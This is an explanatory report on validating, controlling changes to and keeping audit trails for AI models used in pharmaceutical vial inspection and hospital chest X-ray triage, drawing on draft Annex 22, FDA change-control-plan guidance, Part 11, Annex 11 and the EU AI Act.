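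The process comparison is the most useful, but one common shortcut in process testing doesn't work for deep learning. Engineers often test a machine at its upper and lower limits and infer that the settings in between are safe. Older vision software allows a similar shortcut, according to Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) in *Navigating the EU AI Act*. If a program sorts parts by the average brightness of one region, testers can verify it with a few samples near the cut-off. A deep-learning model has no such visible cut-off, so testers have to sample broadly from the images it will receive.

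### What draft Annex 22 requires

The most detailed official rules for validating a model in a drug factory are in *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026), which in February expected a final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give a later publication date of early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when the consultant Sachin Bhandari discussed it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

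The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in the manufacture of medicines. It accepts only models that are static, meaning that they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. It also says that generative AI should not perform these critical tasks, though regulators held a workshop on that exclusion in the summer of 2026. The annex covers the vial camera but not the X-ray tool, although a hospital could still use the annex's method for that tool.

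A company starts by describing the "input sample space", which is everything the model will receive in use, including rare variations. It also identifies inputs that could be faulty or biased, then divides the space into subgroups, for example by type of defect, severity, product or factory site. For the vial camera, these might be hairline cracks, badly seated stoppers, glass particles and fibres, each in every vial size. An expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for the description and the acceptance criteria, and the company must approve both before acceptance testing begins. The criteria can differ between subgroups, so the company could tolerate fewer missed glass particles than missed scuffs on a cap.

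The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company therefore has to know how well its human inspectors perform, which it can measure by testing them on the same vials. Hospitals seldom know how many collapsed lungs their radiologists miss, but the X-ray tool in this example replaces a first-come, first-served queue rather than a radiologist. The hospital can use old time stamps to work out how long urgent films waited in that queue. It should compare the longest waits as well as the average.

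Someone also has to label each test image with the right answer. PIC/S calls for a process that makes these labels very reliable, such as independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. For most X-rays, a hospital would have to rely on several radiologists reading the same image, and they may all make the same mistakes.

The strictest clauses require companies to keep the test data away from the developers. A company can collect the data after training, or set them aside before training and store them under access control, with a log and no other copies. A vial used in training should not normally appear in the final test. The equivalent rule for a hospital would put all of one patient's X-rays in either the training data or the test data, not both. Employees who have had access to the test data may not help to train the model. If the organisation is too small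 for that separation, they may help only alongside a colleague who has not had access.

The company must also investigate and justify any departure from the test plan, such as leaving out some of the test data. Without this rule, a team could improve its results by excluding the most difficult vials.

*AI Governance and QA Framework* (Altrabsheh, Heitmann and Lochbronner, 2022) applies the separation to the decision to use a model as well as to the data. An independent quality-assurance team is responsible for the test data, and both that team and the developers must assess a model before it goes into use. A drug company's quality unit could do this job, but a hospital that applied Annex 22 would have to create such a unit.

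### How many defects are enough?

The PIC/S draft requires the test set and each of its subgroups to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, but it sets no minimum number of test images. Device makers often calculate the number with a formula called the success-run theorem.

Suppose the drug company wants 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1% of defective vials. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the camera would catch each defective vial with a probability of 0.99, and would catch all of *n* vials with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below 5% when *n* is 299. If the camera catches all 299, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The general formula is:

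n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability), rounded up

Reliability here is the required detection rate, 0.99. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections.

The test is hard to pass because a single miss means failure. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only about a 22% chance of catching all 299 defective vials. Even a camera that misses one in a thousand defective vials will fail the test about a quarter of the time. A company could decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need 473 defective vials.

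Such a strict test gives developers a reason to adjust the model and try again, and repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the model, each with a true miss rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, but if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The draft annex therefore requires companies to record how many times they have used each set of test data.

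The company must test good vials too, since a camera that rejected everything would catch all 299 defects. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite an industry practice of making 25–50% of the test set defective and including both obvious and marginal cases. A test set with 299 defective vials would then have about 600 to 1,200 vials in total.

A factory can make that many defective samples by having technicians crack vials, loosen seals and add particles for each subgroup. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* says the defects can be artificial or come from production, as long as the set reliably represents how the real product behaves.

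A hospital has to wait for cases to arrive. If 2% of its chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, it needs about 15,000 X-rays to find 299 cases, and someone has to label all 15,000 reliably. Searching old reports for the diagnosis would be quicker, but it would find only the cases that a radiologist had noticed.

Each subgroup needs its own 299 cases. If a quarter of the films come from portable bedside machines, and the 2% rate holds there too, the hospital needs about 60,000 films in all to test that subgroup. If 5% of the films are of children, it needs about 300,000 at the same rate.

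Errors in the labels make a 1% limit even harder to apply. Suppose radiologists labelled three of the 299 films as collapsed lungs when they showed skin folds. A perfect tool would appear to miss all three and would fail.

Hospitals will usually have to estimate the tool's detection rate rather than prove that it is nearly perfect. If the tool finds 269 of 299 collapsed lungs, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. If it finds 27 of 30 in a subgroup, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval widens to about 74% to 97%, so the tool could be missing anywhere from about 3% to 26% of cases in that subgroup.

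### Where AI rules strain a factory's methods

Zanon Diaz and colleagues examined how a manufacturer could qualify, under the EU's AI Act, a deep-learning system that inspects Class III devices such as stents, pacemakers and heart valves. They reviewed the rules and the literature and consulted experts, but did not test a system.

The study found that much of the existing method for validating manufacturing processes also applies to AI models. Engineers can still qualify the equipment's installation, operation and performance, and control its software versions. The Act sets no numerical threshold for test data, so manufacturers can keep using the success-run theorem. According to the study, however, they may need larger tests because deep-learning models are opaque and their performance can vary.

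The main difficulty is getting representative data. A good factory produces few defects, so it has few real examples of them for training and testing, and some defects are hard to simulate. The AI Act still calls for representative data and for measures against bias throughout the system's life. Existing inspection rules address bias only indirectly, through sampling plans.

Storing training images is another problem. Manufacturers may keep validation records for as long as a patient could live with the device, which can be more than 70 years. Current device rules don't require them to keep the raw training images, but emerging AI standards imply that they should. Zanon Diaz and colleagues warn that for a company with thousands of inspection points, the cost of secure storage could become a barrier to using AI widely. They suggest keeping every image of a defect and a random sample of the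 rest. They also see conflicts over monitoring fixed models and over software that tries to explain a model's decisions.

The paper starts from an uncertain legal premise. It infers that an inspection system would count as a high-risk safety component, but acknowledges that neither device law nor the current standards explicitly mention automated inspection. It also predates the 2026 amendment to the Act, which excludes some quality-control AI. A lighter legal duty might solve the storage problem, but it would not make defects any less rare.

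Their most practical proposal is a trial run before formal validation. The model would run on the production line for two or three months with its results hidden, while human inspectors kept making every decision. The company would then compare the model's results with the inspectors' and go on to formal validation only if the model had performed as expected. This would give the company real images from its own line without putting any patient at risk. A hospital could run the X-ray tool the same way while radiologists worked through their usual queue.

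### Why a pass at one hospital does not carry over to the next

The best-known warning comes from a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had built the model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

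The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a hospital stay with sepsis than to one without it. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use, so these figures do not describe the current product.

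Part of the gap may have come from different definitions of sepsis. Hospitals also differ in their patients, their equipment and how early their doctors order tests, and a model can come to depend on any of these.

The treatment for a collapsed lung can mislead a model that reads X-rays. Doctors often insert a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the model scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain but only 0.77 for those without one. A triage tool is meant to find the patients without a drain, because a doctor has already diagnosed the others. If a hospital's test set contained many follow-up X-rays, the model could pass and then be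 much less useful in the emergency department.

Manufacturers have the same problem when they move a model between factories. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of production problems. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile medicines, and the company then used it at a packaging site. It never rated a problem there as high-risk, although it should have rated some that way. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's account of one client, but it shows why PIC/S lists the factory site among the characteristics that can define a subgroup.

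The commentary *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that success at a few outside hospitals cannot establish that a model will work everywhere. It argues that each hospital should test the model before use and repeat the test later.

In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) propose that a hospital assess its whole clinical process, with the model as one step. They borrow a method from radiotherapy in which staff score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how often it happens, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. In their example, which uses illustrative judgements rather than measurements, a scan-reading model of unknown reliability scores 3 × 8 × 10 =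 240, the highest risk in the process and twice that of a doctor misreading the results. The scores are high because a hospital that knows nothing about how the vendor tested the model has to assume the worst, so Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to share their robustness tests and risk assessments.

The same sample-size problem applies to local testing. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year would need about nine months to collect 299 cases of collapsed lung, and one that takes 3,000 would need five years. A small hospital can still run a useful test if it aims to detect a serious failure rather than confirm the vendor's exact figure. Suppose the vendor reports a 90% detection rate and the hospital collects 30 cases over about six months. If the tool finds only 20 of them, the hospital has good reason to stop using it, because a tool that really detected 90% would find 20 or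 fewer less than once in a thousand tests. If it finds 27, the hospital has ruled out only a gross failure. In either case, the results may not apply to the current model if the vendor updated it during those six months.

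## How can changes be controlled when a model is retrained or its supplier updates it?

A company can control retraining with its existing change procedures if it decides which version goes into use and when. It tests the new version and keeps using the old one until the results are good enough. These procedures work much less well when someone else makes that decision. For example, the owner of a foundation model can replace or withdraw a model that other companies' products depend on.

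### One change, from request to record

Suppose the drug company's glass supplier stops making one type of vial and offers a replacement with a slightly thicker base. Nobody has touched the vial camera's software. A conventional change procedure would still go through six steps:

1. A packaging engineer requests the change, describing the new vial and the reason for it.
2. Staff from production, engineering and quality assess what the new vial could affect, including the filling machine, the medicine's shelf life and the camera. A thicker base bends light differently, so the model might mistake a reflection for a crack.
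3. Engineers run good and defective vials of the new type past the camera, using acceptance criteria they set beforehand. If the camera fails, they retrain the model and test the new version.
4. The quality unit reviews the results and approves or rejects the change.
5. Engineers install the approved version on an agreed date and keep the earlier one in case they need to restore it.
6. Staff file the request, results, signatures and version number, along with the number of the first batch in the new vials.

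A company could most easily overlook a change to the camera at step 2. Clause 10.1 of the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S addresses this risk. Before a tested model goes into operation, the company must put it under change control, along with the system that contains it and the whole process it automates or assists. The clause expressly includes changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, so a new vial counts even if the software stays the same. The company must decide whether a change requires a retest and fully justify any decision not to retest.

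The draft does not specify how much to retest. Nobody can be sure which parts of the image a deep-learning model relies on, so it would be safer to repeat the test for every type of defect, even if engineers argue that a thicker base matters only for cracks near the bottom of the vial. With four types and 299 defective vials for each, technicians would need to prepare 1,196 vials, which is tedious but feasible.

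Clause 10.2 requires configuration control and effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. If the model is a file on the factory's own computer, software can calculate a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A daily comparison with the recorded code would take seconds.

Hospitals could usefully adopt clause 10.1. A new scanner, a different image-compression setting or a decision to X-ray more patients in bed would change the images the X-ray tool receives. But the manager who buys the scanner may not know that the tool exists. A hospital's inventory of algorithms would therefore need to list the equipment that supplies each one with data.

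### Authorising changes in advance

Device makers also need the regulator's agreement to many changes. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which is impractical for a company that retrains its model every few months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorise specified future changes when it authorises the device. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022.

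The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It has the same three-part structure as the FDA's December 2024 edition, which explains the parts as follows:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes.
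- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria and the plan for telling users.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests will control those risks, how one change may affect another, and the combined effect of all of them.

If the company follows the plan, it can release an update without asking the FDA again. It must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its quality system. The FDA therefore reviews the method in advance and relies on the company to apply it honestly. For devices that need premarket approval, the most demanding route, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing controls do not meet the quality-system rules.

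An update that misses an acceptance criterion must not be used. The company may repeat the test if it finds that something unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files, caused the failure. The exception is sensible, but a team under pressure to release the update could abuse it, so someone outside the team should decide when it applies. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it.

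The FDA also recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance an update must reach and how users will hear about it. Companies may leave out trade secrets. The performance requirements are the most useful part for a hospital choosing an X-ray tool. Without them, the hospital knows that the tool may change but not how much worse it could become for some patients.

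The ICH's 2019 guideline Q12 describes a similar arrangement for drug makers, the post-approval change management protocol. A company that wants to move production to a second factory, for example, first submits a protocol listing the studies it will do and the acceptance criteria. Once the regulator has approved the protocol, the company does the studies and reports the results, usually through a quicker procedure than the change would otherwise need. Depending on the agreed procedure, the company may still have to wait for approval before making the change.

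The regulator receives the results of each change under Q12, while under a PCCP it may not see them until it inspects the company or the company makes its next submission. Q12's extra step makes sense for a factory move that happens once in ten years, but it would bring back much of the delay for a model that changes every quarter. As a reasonable compromise, device makers could send the FDA a short report of each update's test results without having to wait for a reply.

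Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical file.

### Retraining the X-ray tool for a new scanner

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the X-ray tool. The software flags chest X-rays that may show a misplaced feeding tube, so that radiologists read them sooner. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model for higher sensitivity and to add compatible X-ray machines.

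A hypothetical plan for the collapsed-lung tool could work the same way. Suppose hospitals are buying a new make of portable scanner, and the plan allows retraining on films from any portable scanner that meets a minimum resolution. The test films must come from at least five hospitals that supplied no training films, and three radiologists must label each one. The test set includes 2,400 films from the new scanner, 400 with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without. It also includes 800 films of collapsed lungs from existing scanners, to check that retraining has not made the model worse at detecting them.

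In the table, sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of other films that it leaves unflagged. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new scanner | Whole interval above 85% | 364 of 400, or 91% (88–93%) | Pass |
| Specificity, new scanner | Whole interval above 92% | 1,900 of 2,000, or 95% (94–96%) | Pass |
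| Sensitivity, new scanner, patients lying flat | Whole interval above 80% | 100 of 120, or 83% (76–89%) | Fail |
| Sensitivity, existing scanners, compared with the original version | Whole interval above a loss of 3 percentage points | 1 point lower (from 2.4 lower to 0.4 higher) | Pass |

The maker cannot release this version. The model flags 94% of collapsed lungs in patients who are sitting up, which raises the overall figure and hides the weaker result for patients lying flat. The maker also cannot lower the pass mark for patients lying flat to 75% after seeing the result. It could collect more films of these patients, retrain the model and test it on new cases. If the new test included another 120 collapsed lungs in patients lying flat, the model would have to flag about 105 of them to pass.

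The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for rolling an update back to the previous version. For example, the plan might require the maker to check the tool against the first 50 collapsed lungs that radiologists find on the new scanner's films, and to roll back the update if the tool missed ten or more. A tool with a true detection rate of 91% would fail this check about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 75% would fail it about 84% of the time.

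One hospital would take too long to reach 50 cases. If it takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, a quarter of them on the new scanner, and finds a collapsed lung on 2%, it will see about 100 relevant cases a year and need six months to reach 50. Ten such hospitals together would need less than three weeks, so the maker should combine their counts and release the update to those ten first.

In this example, rolling back would not give the hospital a working tool for the new scanner, because nobody validated the old version on that scanner's images. The hospital would have to switch the tool off for those films and read them in the order they arrived. The FDA also asks whether makers will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell users about any clinically important differences. Both steps could matter here if the faulty version had left urgent films waiting.

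### Changes that need a new submission

In the feeding-tube example, the maker later retrains the model to find collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but the maker still has to file a new submission because the plan did not include this function. The FDA has not considered what happens when this tool misses a collapsed lung, or how radiologists will handle two kinds of flag.

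Changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the maker of the collapsed-lung tool would need a new submission before the tool could send results directly to patients or clear films without a radiologist. The FDA thinks most changes to the approved indications (the conditions and patients a device is for) would also be hard to judge in advance.

A planned change can fall outside the plan if the company uses a different method from the one the plan describes. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct. The company needs a new submission, as would the X-ray tool's maker if it replaced the three radiologists with one. Changing the plan itself will generally require FDA review too.

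Some changes are too minor to need a submission. These don't belong in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the company only has to document them in its quality system.

### Small changes can add up

If a protocol compares each new version only with the previous one and allows a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity each time, the X-ray tool's sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates without the tool failing a test. The FDA recommends that makers compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. If the two-point limit applies to the comparison with the original, sensitivity should stay at about 88% or higher, however many updates there are.

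This safeguard has gaps. The original version cannot serve as a baseline for scanners it never supported. Average sensitivity can also stay the same while the tool improves for one group of patients, such as adults, and worsens for another, such as children. The limits on losses therefore need to apply to each important subgroup as well.

Minor changes outside the plan are harder to track. A slightly different threshold, a new image-processing library and a redesigned alert may each be too small to report, and nobody outside the company adds them up. The maker could test the current product once a year, on new films, against the version the FDA authorised. That test would measure the combined effect of all the changes, whether or not they were in the plan.

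US law prevents one form of gradual decline. A company using the 510(k) route must compare its device with an older one. If the older device has a PCCP, the comparison must be with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. A later version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

### Should a model keep learning in use?

A continuously learning model updates itself from new cases without anyone approving each version first. It could adapt to a hospital's own scanners and patients, and adjust within days when either changed. A static model keeps making the same mistakes until its maker releases an update.

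The FDA is willing to consider plans that include automatic updates and suggests that makers set firm limits on what may change. AI devices on the US market were still "locked" when Healthcare Dive reported on the guidance in December 2024. European drug regulators have been stricter, and their draft Annex 22 rules out continuous learning for critical tasks. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for the draft to cover more advanced models too, with controls based on risk. The EMA has been reassessing the exclusions in the PIC/S draft.

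The main argument against continuous learning in hospitals is that they see too few cases to test each new version of a model. A hospital that sees 400 cases of collapsed lung a year has about 33 a month. If the model changed every month, staff could test each version on at most 33 new cases, and none of those could also be used for training. A sample that small would reveal only a serious failure. If the model changed every day, a test would be meaningless because there would be only about one new case per version.

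The model also needs correct answers to learn from, and these would come mostly from radiologists who had already seen its flags. If a flag made a radiologist more likely to report a doubtful shadow as a collapsed lung, the model would learn to flag more such shadows. Complaints would also be harder to investigate, because 200 hospitals could soon have 200 different models, and the maker could infer little about the others from a fault in one.

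The strictest rules, in the draft Annex 22, apply to drug manufacturing, where frequent testing is most practical because a factory can make its own test vials. But drug makers have less to gain from continuous learning than hospitals do, because they can keep the lamps, vials and line speed the same, while hospitals cannot choose their patients.

For both example models, the better option is to train new versions in the background and release one only after it passes a fixed test. This would provide most of the benefit of automatic updates, and a PCCP already allows it. Automatic updates are easier to defend when the correct answer becomes available quickly and often. For example, software that predicts blood glucose an hour ahead can check every prediction against a sensor reading.

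### When the supplier makes the change

Device makers already have to assess and monitor their suppliers. Where applicable, the purchasing controls in ISO 13485 also require a written agreement that the supplier will notify the device maker before any change that could affect whether the supplied product meets the device maker's requirements. When a device maker learns of a change, it has to determine whether the change affects its device.

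For software, IEC 62304 adds rules on "software of unknown provenance", which includes general-purpose software not written for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. The device maker must identify the exact version and, for higher-risk software, specify what it has to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults. This works well for an operating system or an image library, because the device maker has its own copy, which doesn't change until the maker installs the supplier's new version.

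Many foundation models run only on their owner's computers, and the device maker sends data and receives answers over the internet. The owner can alter the model, its built-in instructions or its safety filters without changing anything on the device maker's side, and can shut down an old version even if a medical device depends on it. The device maker has no model file, so it can't use a checksum to detect changes. No list of known faults could cover everything a general-purpose model might get wrong.

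A supplier can cause similar trouble by updating a narrower model. Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a routine update that replaces the detection model inside a vial-inspection system. The screen may look the same, but the drug company is no longer using the model it validated.

Contracts can help device companies control supplier updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to review their agreements' terms on version control, notice of updates, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. However, a small device company may have little bargaining power against a model owner with millions of other customers. In the EU, the amended AI Act also requires component suppliers to share information with providers, but this duty does not require them to keep an old version running.

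Manufacturers need ways to detect changes that nobody told them about. In August 2026, the FDA asked for suggestions on how to detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer could send the model the same 300 X-rays every night and compare its answers with stored ones. If an update changed the answers on a random 1% of X-rays, this test would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. The manufacturer would still have to find out whether the new answers were better or worse, and the update might already have affected patients that day.

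The nightly check is this simple only if the model is deterministic. If its answers to the same film vary between runs, the maker needs many more films to detect a change in the overall pattern. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a related gap in the quality rules. They require new verification when a device's design changes after it goes on sale, but a generative AI product may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct modification.

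The most reliable solution is to run a fixed copy of the model on computers that the device maker or hospital controls. This is possible when the model's owner lets others download it, and it makes the model much more like ordinary purchased software, with a version number and a checksum. The device maker then has to pay for the computers, handle security and install any improvements itself, and it may still know little about the training data. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a device whose errors could seriously harm a patient. If no copy is available, the contract should give the maker enough notice to validate a replacement, and the hospital needs a way to work without the tool.

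### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises the possibility that the developer of a foundation model could voluntarily send the agency a confidential "master file" about it. According to Hall Render, the file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups and the developer's commitments on updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own submission. FDA reviewers would read the file, but the device maker might never see it.

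The idea comes from drug regulation. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that it resembles how a manufacturer of gel capsules can disclose its secret ingredients and methods to the FDA but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules. The FDA reviews this kind of submission, called a drug master file, when a drug application refers to it, but does not approve the file itself. The file's owner must notify the companies that rely on it of any changes.

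A drug company can also protect itself in ways that a device maker using a model over the internet cannot. The drug company takes delivery of the capsules, tests or verifies each lot before use, and can keep a stock while it looks for another supplier. The device maker has no copy of the model to store, and the supplier may change the model the day after the device maker tests it.

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and device makers would remain responsible for showing that their own products are safe and effective. They could therefore be responsible for weaknesses described in a document they are not allowed to read. With drug master files, the FDA sends the details of any deficiency to the file's owner and tells the drug company only that there is one. If the agency did the same for AI, a device maker might learn that the model had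 a problem but not enough about it to protect patients.

The file would still be useful because several device makers may build on the same model, and without a shared file each would submit its own incomplete account of the model. It would do more for change control if developers also promised to keep each version available for a fixed period and to update the file before releasing a new version. Because the scheme is voluntary, the FDA could not require such promises, and developers may see little reason to make them while the market is so small. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

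The FDA presents the paper as a basis for discussion, not as draft guidance, and took comments until 19 October 2026. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. PCCPs took more than five years to go from a discussion paper in April 2019 to final guidance in December 2024, although the FDA authorised the first ones long before that. Master files could also come into use early, because model developers could use the FDA's existing master file programme for devices.

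## What should an audit trail record when AI takes part in a decision?

An audit trail should let an investigator work out, months later, which version of a model received which data, what it produced, what the staff saw and what they did next. Drug and device makers already keep audit trails under rules that deal well with people who enter, alter or delete records, but regulators did not write those rules for a model that produces results by itself. A log also cannot fully explain why a deep-learning model gave a particular output.

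### Who changed what, and when

Suppose a laboratory technician measures the strength of a medicine at 94% of the labelled amount, below the 95% minimum. The technician repeats the test, gets 96% and deletes the first result. Anyone who reads only the final record will think the batch passed at the first attempt. An audit trail is a protected, time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted data, so it would still contain the 94% result.

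The American rules, eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), cover electronic records that any FDA regulation requires, so they apply to both drug and device makers. The computer must generate the audit trail, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

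For medicines, the EU's equivalent is Annex 11 to its GMP guide. Under the current edition, from 2011, companies should consider an audit trail on the basis of a risk assessment. The draft replacement, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, went out for consultation in July 2025 and would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data (ProPharma, *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*). In April, regulators had about 2,900 comments to work through (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). The final text is due to go to the European Commission by the end of the year (EMA, 2026, *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*).

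Under the draft, the system records the user, the old and new values and the time, and prompts the user for a reason whenever a value changes. Nobody may edit the trail. Only an administrator who takes no part in production may switch it off, and switching it off must create an entry.

Inspectors expect records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which is abbreviated as ALCOA. If a worker checking vials rejects one by hand, she should record it under her own login, in readable form, and at the time rather than at the end of the shift. The company should keep that first entry, and it should be correct. A longer version, ALCOA+, stresses that records should also be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

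### What these rules miss

Part 11 requires audit trails of "operator entries and actions", and the draft Annex 11 requires them for "all manual user interactions". When the camera rejects a vial, no operator enters anything. The factory would still count the rejects for its batch record, but its audit trail could satisfy a literal reading of both texts without recording the model's version or the score it gave the vial.

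The draft's request for a reason also assumes a human user. If a technician changes a weight from 10.2 g to 12.0 g and types "copying error", a colleague can check that explanation against the printout from the scales, but nobody can check a model's output that way.

The draft's section on alarms comes closer to what a hospital needs for an X-ray flag. It requires the system to log automatically each alarm and its time, who acknowledged it and when, and any comment that person made. A hospital that treated each flag as an alarm would know how staff responded but not what led to the flag, and it would have no entry for a film that the tool wrongly left unflagged. The log would also be voluntary, since Annex 11 covers only the manufacture of medicines and Part 11 does not normally cover a hospital's own patient records.

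Under the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article lists required fields only for certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, and these fields include the people who verified each match. The maker of an X-ray tool must decide which events serve the Act's purposes, so two makers could comply with very different logs.

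The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that uses such a tool to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though data-protection law can change that period. Six months is short for radiology, because a patient may complain about a missed diagnosis years later. The rule in Part 11 would suit hospitals better, since they would keep the AI log for as long as the radiologist's report on the same film.

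### A record for one X-ray

The table shows what a hospital might store for a single flag. The case is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Film** | Examination 48213, portable scanner, patient lying flat, taken at 02:14 |
| **Input** | Link to the image in the hospital's archive, with the image's checksum |
| **Model and software** | Model 3.2, with the checksum of its file; software 5.1.4 |
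| **Settings** | Flag any film that scores 0.60 or more |
| **Output** | Flag for a collapsed right lung at 02:15; film moved from 14th in the queue to first |
| **Confidence** | 0.71 |
| **What the radiologist saw** | A red flag beside the film; no score and no heat map |
| **What the radiologist did** | Opened the film at 02:21; at 02:26 reported a skin fold and no collapsed lung, and marked the flag as wrong |
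| **Later finding** | CT scan at 09:40 showed a small collapsed lung; a second radiologist added this entry at 11:05 |

The hospital can tell from this record that the radiologist dismissed a correct flag. If the log had ended with the tool's output, the case would look like a success. If the hospital had kept only the radiologist's report, nobody could tell whether the tool had flagged the film. The second radiologist adds the CT result as a new entry and leaves the 02:26 report unchanged, which follows the Part 11 rule on changes.

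The recorded confidence score of 0.71 means a 71% chance of a collapsed lung only if the maker has shown that about 71% of films with that score come from patients who have one. The score cannot have influenced the radiologist, because the screen did not display it.

The tool should create the same kind of record for every film it does not flag. The most dangerous error is an unflagged collapsed lung that waits in the queue for hours, and a log of only flagged films would omit it.

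*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that recording inputs, outputs and version numbers is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. IAPP similarly says that a named reviewer with the authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, would prove human oversight, but an organisation chart would not. The two entries about the radiologist provide some of this evidence, but they cover only what was on her screen, and she may not have noticed all of it.

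### Language models need a longer record

Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads the patient's old reports and writes a two-line summary beside each flag. The X-ray record links to one image that will not change. The summary depends on several texts and settings, most of which the radiologist never sees:

- the full prompt, including the instructions that the device maker wrote and the software adds each time
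- the documents the software retrieved, in the version it retrieved, because a colleague may correct an old report the next day
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word
- the supplier's exact model version, since a product name may cover several versions
- the complete output, including any drafts the user rejected

The audit trail should keep rejected drafts for the same reason it should keep the technician's deleted test. If a doctor keeps regenerating a summary until one suits, a record of only the last version is misleading about how reliable the model is.

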